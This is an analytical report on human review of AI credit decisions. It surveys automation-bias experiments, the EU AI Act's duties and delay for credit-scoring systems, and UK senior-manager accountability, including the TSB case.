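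So a reviewer who rarely follows a biased system can still pass on some of its bias. How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it, so a bank would learn little by asking its reviewers how much they rely on it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

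Real underwriters can often telephone someone or read a bank statement, but the professionals in the experiment saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used. They could outperform the AI only by weighing those facts better.

### Lenders with information of their own

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied lenders who did have other information. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers take goods and pay later. All used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation, but could still lend more or less than that amount.

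The suppliers received the slider in December 2018. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among those suppliers than among the rest, according to the working paper *Machine + Man* (2019). The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts to credit limits and a smaller number of large increases, without lending more overall.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the platform had little data. For listed companies and private companies with social media accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Suppliers with the slider did worse when several suppliers were competing for the same customer, but their sales orders rose, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

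Costello and colleagues measured whole portfolios, so their results do not show how many individual adjustments were right. Two months is also a short time to judge credit, and suppliers who know their customers may differ from a bank's staff. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers add value by knowing things the software does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's circumstances did. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used soft information, which is hard to record on a form, and less when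 they were tired or had conflicting incentives. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought the officers back.

However, a reviewer does not necessarily know more than the algorithm about a difficult case. In the car-loan experiment *Rise of the Machines*, researchers randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters matched it on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones. On this evidence, a bank that sends only its doubtful cases to people, as Ruiz's does, may be giving them the cases they are worst at, unless they can find information that is not in the file.

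### Explanations that hid the errors

Reviewers might catch more errors if the software explained its decisions. *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), tested this on 8,860 UK adults, who were members of the public, not bank staff. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five credit decisions and chose whether to accept or challenge each one. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals, one caused by false data and two by the algorithm's poor reasoning.

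One group saw only a list of the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which factors it had used and how important each was, and one of these groups also saw the exact rule behind the decision. The shares below for the group that saw the rule are approximate, because they come from adding the reported differences to the first group's results.

| Share who challenged the decision | List of data | Factors and exact rule |
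|---|---|---|
| The two correct decisions (average) | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | 92% |
| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 31% |

The fullest explanation made people worse at noticing bad reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that this explanation may have led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule, when the problem was the rule. The extra detail may also have made errors harder to spot. People who saw any of the fuller explanations were still more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

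These results give values for the formula. With the list of data, participants challenged an average of 73% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. A reviewer who did the same would cut a 10% error rate to 7.2%. With the rule, participants challenged 61% of the wrong decisions, which would give a final error rate of 8.4%. Both rates are better than 10%, but three of the five decisions were wrong, and the researchers had warned participants to expect errors. The false data was also easy to find because the correct data appeared beside it, while Ruiz's underwriter had only the wrong version.

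Explanations worked better in a field experiment on real loan applications. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested human evaluators with either limited or rich information, and with the algorithm's reasons either shown or hidden. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but helped them choose better when to disagree. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. When evaluators disagreed too often, the results got worse.

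Evaluators made their best corrections when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, for example when its stated reasons did not fit the case. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang also found that explanations improved decisions at an Asian microloan company if evaluators had plenty of information as well. The two papers share two authors and a similar setting, so they provide weaker support than two independent studies would.

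This result may differ from the FCA's because the explanations let people compare different things. Reviewers can spot a possible mistake when the stated reason conflicts with the rest of the file, but a clear statement of the rule can make a bad decision look sound. This matters for language models because they can write a fluent case for whatever they recommend. None of these credit experiments tested that kind of explanation, but the FCA's participants became more confident and less accurate after reading simple tables.

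A bank could use contradictions to decide which files a person reviews. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions above contain a contradiction, and that these include 600 of the 1,000 errors. If the same reviewer sees only those files, they correct 180 errors and make 70 correct decisions wrong. The final error rate is 8.9%, compared with 11.5% when the reviewer checked everything.

### Rare errors, long queues and incentives

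People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but if the same thing happens there, reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves and errors become rarer, even though they would need to catch a larger share to be of any use.

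A long queue limits how many errors even a careful reviewer can find. If checking a file properly takes 30 minutes, an underwriter with 40 files and an eight-hour day can check only 16 and must pass the other 24 unchecked. An underwriter who found three-quarters of the errors in those 16 files would find only 30% of all the errors (0.4 × 0.75), the same share as the reviewer who made the results worse.

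Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that volunteers in a simulated flight task made fewer errors with an automated aid if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The monthly count of failed overrides at Ruiz's bank does not hold reviewers accountable for either, because it covers only one kind of mistake.

Financial incentives can also fail to make reviewers follow good advice. The Joint Research Centre's professionals earned more if they chose well, yet they did not follow advice that would have increased their earnings. They received no feedback between choices, so they could not learn that the AI was choosing better than they were.

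### Training, planted errors and deciding first

Warning people about a problem does not seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. The Joint Research Centre warned one group that its AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the other group followed a fair AI. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Much of the research they reviewed was on aviation and process control.

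Letting people see an automated system fail seems to work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

A bank could do something similar by planting files with known errors in its reviewers' queues. This would make errors less rare and let the bank estimate c. With 200 planted errors and a true rate of 30%, the estimate would usually be within about six percentage points. The bank would also need to plant files with correct but surprising recommendations, since a reviewer could score well on the errors by overriding everything.

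The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones. In the FCA's experiment, the people who saw only the list of data caught 92% of refusals based on false data but 51% of those that ignored a relevant factor. A bank that planted only false data, which is easy to invent, could conclude that its reviewers were excellent when they were missing about half of the refusals that ignored a relevant factor.

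Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). With these methods, people followed wrong advice less often than when they received advice with an explanation, but they liked the more demanding methods less. In one version of Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants also predicted first, and the results still did not meet the researchers' standards for reliability and fairness.

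*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants predicted the behaviour of 50 defendants. After each prediction, a program chose whether to offer advice. Participants did better when the program had been trained to give advice only when it was likely to help than when it always gave advice. The participants were again members of the public, and the decisions were about bail, not loans.

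Deciding before seeing the automated recommendation helps only if the reviewer's own judgement is useful. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the bankers who worked without an AI chose no better than chance, so recording their views first would have preserved independent opinions of little value. This remedy seems more promising for fraud investigators like Bank of America's, who had other evidence to consult. It would do little for an underwriter who sees only a score.

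### Whether oversight gives flawed systems cover

Some of these results led Ben Green, who co-authored the loan experiments, to argue against relying on human review at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things they mostly cannot do, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green thought such rules could do harm by making a flawed system seem safe to adopt. The agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing the system, who becomes a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, but Green thought the fault began with the policy, before any accident.

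An experiment at a large German savings bank gives some support to the idea that a human presence is reassuring in itself. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), customers were more likely to follow AI investment advice if a human banker had the final say over it. This was not because they thought the banker had improved the advice. The advice was sound and customers gained by following it, but a banker's involvement would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

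Green's argument concerns government, where an agency can decide not to use an algorithm. A bank's choice is less clear, because the alternative to a flawed model is often an underwriter who also makes mistakes. The algorithm in the car loan experiment did better than people, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals gave up money by ignoring theirs. Green and Chen note that judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, so the software did not lead to the lasting increase in releases that its supporters had hoped for. Removing the human might have reduced errors in some of these cases, even though human review is meant to be a safeguard.

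Defenders of oversight reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Better together*, an article on the Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A person can listen to an applicant whose income fell because of an illness, and can be asked to justify the answer. That is a good reason to let refused applicants reach someone who can change the decision, but a weaker reason to have an underwriter click through 40 files a day without speaking to any applicants.

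The successful field experiments are a stronger reply, because they show that review can improve lending when people have useful information and override selectively. Green's own proposal would allow such review if an agency justified using the algorithm and showed evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public or its representatives then approved the plan.

A bank could gather such evidence about its underwriters only if it learned how the applicants they rejected would have repaid, which it could do by lending to a random sample of them. If Ruiz's 8.9% chance of default is typical, the bank would lose about $112 per loan on average. A thousand loans would cost about $112,000 and let the bank estimate the default rate to within about two percentage points.

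## The EU AI Act's duties for makers and users of credit-scoring systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, will soon require banks to assign the review of automated credit scores to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act divides responsibility for an AI system between its provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into use, and its deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring system from a vendor is a deployer, while a bank that builds and uses its own is both provider and deployer.

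The Act covers learned models but not software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would not have applied to the programs that failed at Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank. It is less clear whether the Act covers simple statistical scorecards. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns that this uncertainty pushes financial firms towards cautious assumptions about its scope.

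### Which financial uses are high-risk

The main duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In private finance, these are systems used to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of where the limits are. The public consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

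| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Scoring a company, even if its owner backs the loan |
| Assessing a borrower and setting the interest rate in one system | Setting the rate in a separate system |
| Deciding whether to raise a credit card limit | Deciding on a premium credit card or a holiday loan |
| Accepting or pricing life and health insurance | Pricing car or home insurance; checking health insurance claims |

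Systems used to detect money laundering are also outside the high-risk class unless they help to assess creditworthiness. A bank could therefore use a machine-learning model to freeze customers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, as Bank of America did with fixed rules, without having to meet any of the duties for high-risk systems.

A lender might try to exploit the line between scoring and pricing by putting the two tasks in separate systems and charging some people a rate they cannot afford. The European Commission's draft addresses this by treating connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences the decision about a person.

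A credit-scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act even with a human reviewer. The Act is stricter on this point than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A credit bureau's scoring system is also high-risk when another company makes the lending decision, whether or not that company draws strongly on the score.

### What each side must do

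The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out most of the deployer's duties, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provider's.

| Task | Provider, usually the vendor | Deployer, usually the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use |
| Data | Train and test on relevant, representative data and look for bias | Feed in relevant, representative data, as far as it controls them |
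| Documents | Write technical documentation and instructions | Follow the instructions |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Monitoring | Track performance after sale | Monitor use, report serious incidents and suspend a system that seems to present a risk |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs for at least six months |
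| Openness | Register the system in an EU database | Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them |

The provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance before sale and does not need an outside body's approval. Breaches of most of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers also have more freedom to look for discrimination than American lenders do. A 2026 amendment lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if they cannot find and correct bias in any other way. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Deployers may do the same in some circumstances, but the amendment does not require them to.

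### Automation bias in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, requires a provider to supply the system in a form that lets reviewers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output; the Act's term for this is automation bias.

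The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and its degree of autonomy, so a lender might comply by having staff watch the overall results and intervene when something looks wrong. (Only for remote biometric identification does Article 14 require two people to verify a result.)

The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of the causes of over-reliance, such as the long queue and the one-sided count of overrides at Dana Ruiz's bank. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could add a warning to the screen and argue that it had made reviewers aware, although warnings have done little to reduce over-reliance in experiments.

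The bank's duty to assign people with "authority" and "necessary support" to oversee the software may do more. Arguably, an underwriter who risks a bad performance review for overriding the software lacks authority, and one who has twelve minutes for each file lacks support. But the Act sets no minimum time per file or required rate of detected errors, so a supervisor would have to argue each case individually.

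### Duties that banks can meet through banking law

The Act lets banks meet some of its duties through the internal governance that financial law already requires. A bank that complies with those governance rules automatically meets the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. It can keep the system's logs with the records it already holds for its supervisor. If the bank is also the system's provider, its existing governance can satisfy most of the duty to run a quality management system.

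The exemption mentions only the monitoring duty, so a bank probably still has to suspend a system that seems to present a risk, and tell the vendor and the authorities. It also doesn't cover the duties on human oversight or input data.

Financial supervisors will generally enforce the Act against the firms they already supervise. This avoids sending two sets of inspectors to the same bank, but much of banking law aims to keep banks solvent, and a model that refuses a few hundred good borrowers barely affects solvency. A bank's ordinary governance may not include checks for such refusals. Commonwealth Bank's three lines of defence, for example, did not catch its missing cash reports.

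### When a bank becomes the provider

A bank that buys a system can take over the provider's duties without intending to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a "substantial modification" to one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third could apply to a bank that uses a general-purpose language model to judge loan applicants.

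A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it when first assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but must still cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this duty expressly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception suits the maker of a general language model better than a vendor whose product is already a credit score.

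It is difficult to tell whether retraining an AI system counts as a substantial change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that AI systems change frequently. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on which changes are substantial.

### A retrained model that refuses parents

Suppose a bank buys a scoring system in 2028 and retrains it on the records of 50,000 past customers. The vendor's version distinguished income gaps caused by job loss from those caused by parental leave. The bank's records show the gaps but not the reasons, so the bank drops the field for the reason.

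Among the past customers, 2,700 had a gap after losing a job, and 12% of them defaulted. Another 300 had been on parental leave, and 4% of them defaulted. The retrained model cannot distinguish the two groups, so it bases its estimate for both on their combined default rate of 11.2% (336 of 3,000). Because the bank refuses anyone above 8%, it now turns away parents, most of them women, whose real risk is half that limit.

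Who has broken the Act depends largely on whether the vendor planned for customers to retrain the system.

| | Vendor planned for this retraining | Vendor did not plan for it, and it affects compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the retrained system | The vendor | The bank |
| Possible breaches by the vendor | Poor risk management or instructions, if it ignored the danger of missing fields | Withholding documents or known faults from the bank |
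| Possible breaches by the bank | Ignoring instructions; feeding in files that omit the reason for the gap; careless oversight | Most of the provider's duties, including those on training data and documentation, as well as its own as deployer |

The first reading would, oddly, make the vendor responsible for training records that the bank chose and the vendor may never have seen, because the Act's rules on training data bind the provider. The deployer's duty on data covers only what it feeds into the system in use. A careful vendor would therefore forbid retraining, or specify which fields the data must contain and which tests to run. If the bank ignored those conditions, its retraining would no longer be what the vendor had planned for, and the bank would probably become the provider.

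On the second reading, the bank may not know that it is a provider. It has to test the retrained model to find out whether the change affected compliance, but a bank that sees itself as a customer might leave testing to the vendor. It could first learn that it is a provider when a supervisor asks for technical documentation that nobody has written.

The bank also has to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* applies this duty to deployers that evaluate creditworthiness or insurance prices. A good assessment would list the groups the system is likely to harm, and might have identified parents returning to work as one of them.

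It's also possible that nobody broke the Act, which requires reasonable precautions but does not guarantee a correct decision. The vendor might have warned about missing fields in general terms, and the bank might have compared approval rates for women and men, as instructed. Parents returning from leave made up 0.6% of the bank's past customers. If they are as rare among applicants, the comparison could easily have missed them.

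### No right to compensation

The refused parents receive no money under any of these readings, because the Act's fines go to public budgets. A person can complain to the supervising authority and ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. Suppose one of the parents borrowed €15,000 from another lender over five years at 9% interest, and the bank would have charged 6%. The wrong refusal cost that parent about €1,280 in extra interest, which the Act does not require anyone to repay.

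In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate law for claims of this kind, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, thought this would be too difficult for people who could not see how the system worked. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

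The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer, much as under Article 25 of the AI Act. But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability, so the directive does not cover the €1,280.

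The parents have a better chance under older law. A 2004 EU directive forbids sex discrimination in the supply of services, including indirect discrimination, and requires member states to ensure that victims can get compensation. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to prove that there was none. The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by unlawful use of their data, but under either law someone has to discover the pattern first.

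Consumer organisations may be better placed to do this. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Act has been on the list of laws they can enforce through collective court actions. They can ask a court to stop a breach and seek money for consumers where EU or national law already provides for it. They cannot use this power to enforce the duties for high-risk systems, because those duties do not yet apply.

### The delay to December 2027

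The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk credit and insurance systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and guidance, as CERRE explains, but the Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates.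 The duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready.

The Act will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but private lenders have no such deadline.

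The Act's preamble treats a significant change as a substantial modification. If the bank in the example had installed its system in November 2027 and retrained it in 2028 as the vendor had planned, neither company would have high-risk duties towards the parents. If the vendor had not planned for the retraining and the retraining affected compliance, the Act would apply and the bank would be the provider. The exemption gives lenders a reason to install new systems before the deadline and then avoid improving them. The exemption could cover many systems, since the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) found that 92% of EU banks were already using AI, though not necessarily for credit scoring.

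### The dispute over overlapping rules

Banks argue that much of the Act requires what they already do. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, compared the Act with banking and payments law, focusing mainly on credit scoring, and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions. A European Parliament resolution that month called on the authorities to avoid unnecessary burdens, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*.

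Hogan Lovells points out that a bank that follows the old rules does not necessarily follow the new ones, even though the two do not contradict each other. Findings from the European Central Bank (ECB) support this. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. The bank in the example would have needed to do this work to notice that its records omitted the reason for a gap in income.

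An August 2025 opinion from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) explains how existing insurance law applies to AI that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as software that prices car insurance. Under the opinion, insurers should manage data, keep records and provide human oversight in proportion to the risk. The opinion creates no new duties, but it means that supervisors can still ask a car insurer how its model works, even if the Act does not class the model as high-risk.

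Industry's best argument for the delay is that companies could not prepare properly for requirements whose technical standards did not yet exist. EDRi and other civil society groups opposed the delay, saying it would weaken protections the EU had already agreed. The missing standards justify some extra time for vendors, who must design and document the systems. They are a weaker reason to postpone deployers' duties, because a bank can give an underwriter enough time to read a file without a European standard.

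## Senior managers' personal accountability in the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act places its duties on companies. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law, but its regulators can fine an individual executive when the part of the firm they run breaks the rules. Two regulators share this power. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers.

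### Named people and reasonable steps

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks on 7 March 2016 and later applied to insurers and most other financial firms. It followed a parliamentary commission's finding in 2013 that senior bankers could escape blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to a collective decision.

Anyone taking a senior management role needs a regulator's approval and a statement of what they are responsible for. The firm must also keep a map of these responsibilities so that it can see whether any area has no one in charge. Certification rules cover less senior staff who could do serious harm, and require the firm to confirm every year that they are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone at the firm, and would cover an underwriter like Dana Ruiz's.

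A senior manager can become personally liable in two main ways. Under the statutory duty of responsibility, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant area at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Separately, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their area complies with the rules. The regulator bears the burden of proof in both cases. Parliament had first legislated to make managers prove their own diligence, but repealed that provision in 2016.

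The UK's senior managers regime would have helped Commonwealth Bank's committee decide who was accountable for the missing cash reports, because British banks must record in advance what each senior manager is responsible for. Even so, two executives could each read their statements of responsibilities as making the other responsible for the list of transaction codes.

AI makes such overlaps more likely because no senior management role exists specifically for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that many people may be involved. For an automated lending tool, these could include the head of retail lending, the chief operations officer and the chief risk officer. Since May 2024 the PRA has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management. That manager answers for testing the model, but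 the head of lending would still answer for the cut-off and the number of files in an underwriter's queue.

### How TSB's technology chief relied on a letter

The best guide to what counts as "reasonable steps" when a bank relies on a supplier is a case about ordinary banking software, not machine learning. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the following year and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's platform. TSB hired SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, to build, test and run the new system.

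TSB moved its data to a new system on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and was not fully resolved until December 2018, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). The PRA and the FCA fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who was the bank's chief information officer during the move, £81,620. This was the first action against anyone for breaching the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*.

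The PRA easily identified the right person because TSB had split its outsourcing duties between two senior managers, and its records listed Abarca as responsible for the relationship with SABIS. He knew the supplier well, having run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB.

SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important functions. By October 2017 TSB had moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had run into problems. A report that Abarca helped write that month found that some of these problems came from defects the tests had missed. In a report to the board the same month, the chief risk officer raised a concern that TSB still could not understand the full risk in the services SABIS would provide.

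On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm their readiness, and three did so by the next day. SABIS then wrote to Abarca that some tests remained but that it felt "comfortable" they would raise no concern. The fourth confirmation came on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of these statements mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April Abarca attested in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers for the final decision included a 972-page memorandum but not SABIS's letter.

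The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too much on the letter. The last column below applies its criticisms to a bank that buys an AI model, a comparison the PRA did not make.

| What Abarca had | What the PRA found missing | Equivalent for a vendor's AI |
|---|---|---|
| A letter saying SABIS expected to be ready | Evidence of completed work, and some challenge to the letter | Test results for the version in use |
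| Subcontractors' confirmations, relayed by SABIS | A check on whether SABIS had examined them critically | Proof that the vendor tests any model it buys from someone else |
| Faults in the services that had already moved | A formal reassessment of SABIS | A fresh review when complaints or overrides reveal errors |
| Contracts that met the outsourcing rules | Supervision that matched the contracts | Use of the bank's contractual rights to information and audit |

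Abarca could have asked SABIS which tests were unfinished, waited for the results and shown the letter to the board. He did not need to read code to do any of this.

### What the precedent means for bought-in AI

Most firms in the regulators' 2026 survey relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for the AI they bought. By the PRA's reasoning, that would not be enough by itself for an important system. The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and it applied this even though TSB's supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same group as the bank. A bank usually knows much less about an outside vendor than about a company in its own group.

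The precedent has limits. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The migration involved nearly everything TSB did and was practically impossible to reverse, whereas a bank can usually replace a faulty lending model with the previous one. The PRA found that Abarca's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, which implies that a manager can make a decision that turns out badly and still comply. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly.

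Abarca's fine was modest, at about 38 days' pay. The PRA took 15% of his annual income of £777,357, which came to £116,600, and deducted 30% because he settled early. A public finding can end a career, so it probably deters managers more than the size of the fine suggests. But fines on individuals are rare. When Starling's sanctions screening was incomplete, for example, the FCA fined the bank.

TSB's customers also received none of the fine, because such penalties go to the Treasury. A British customer harmed by an automated decision must first complain to the firm and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The regime therefore gives the regulator someone to question but does little directly for a person who is refused a loan.

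### The Treasury Committee's request for guidance

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, reported that the regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. It urged them to abandon a "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. It also recommended stress tests for market shocks caused by AI.

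The committee accepted that detailed rules are hard to write for a fast-changing technology, but thought the existing approach gave firms "little practical clarity", as quoted in The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*. A week later, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that lawyers were asking the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures.

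Some in the industry thought it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI that they do not fully understand. The FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Abarca's case supports the FCA's position up to a point, since the questions he failed to ask were simple. But a completed test proves less about a learned model than about a payment system, where it is easy to check whether a cash machine dispenses the money. A manager who asks only whether the tests are finished would miss that a lending model can pass its accuracy test and still refuse a small group of good borrowers for a bad reason.

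In its reply to the committee, the Bank of England rejected the "wait and see" label and said it wanted to create conditions in which responsible adoption could thrive. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the reply. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* describes general industry support for the British approach, which had allowed rapid adoption. Firms were not asking for an AI law, but they had no way to tell in advance whether their controls would satisfy a regulator.

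### The Mills Review and the scale of autonomy

While the committee waited for its guidance, the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI might change retail finance by 2030. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, predicts that firms and consumers will delegate more decisions to AI, which will start and carry out transactions within agreed limits. One in five UK adults was already open to letting AI make decisions for them.

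The review describes growing autonomy by the role left to the human. Manchanda and Lovegrove, in *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, set out its five-step scale, which begins with the human as operator, then collaborator, then consultant. An academic scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), starts with the same three roles and ends with approver and observer, and the review's top two steps appear to correspond to these. Applied to lending, the five roles would look roughly like this:

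| Human's role | Example in lending | What a senior manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An underwriter asks the software to add up an applicant's debts | The underwriter's decisions |
| Collaborator | The underwriter and the software each work on parts of the file | Who did which part, and whether each corrected the other |
| Consultant | The software runs the case and asks the underwriter about unclear points | Whether it asks when it should |
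| Approver | The software decides, but seeks approval for large or unusual loans | The rule for seeking approval, and how carefully staff review |
| Observer | The software lends by itself while an employee watches and can stop it | Limits set in advance, and how quickly staff notice a fault |

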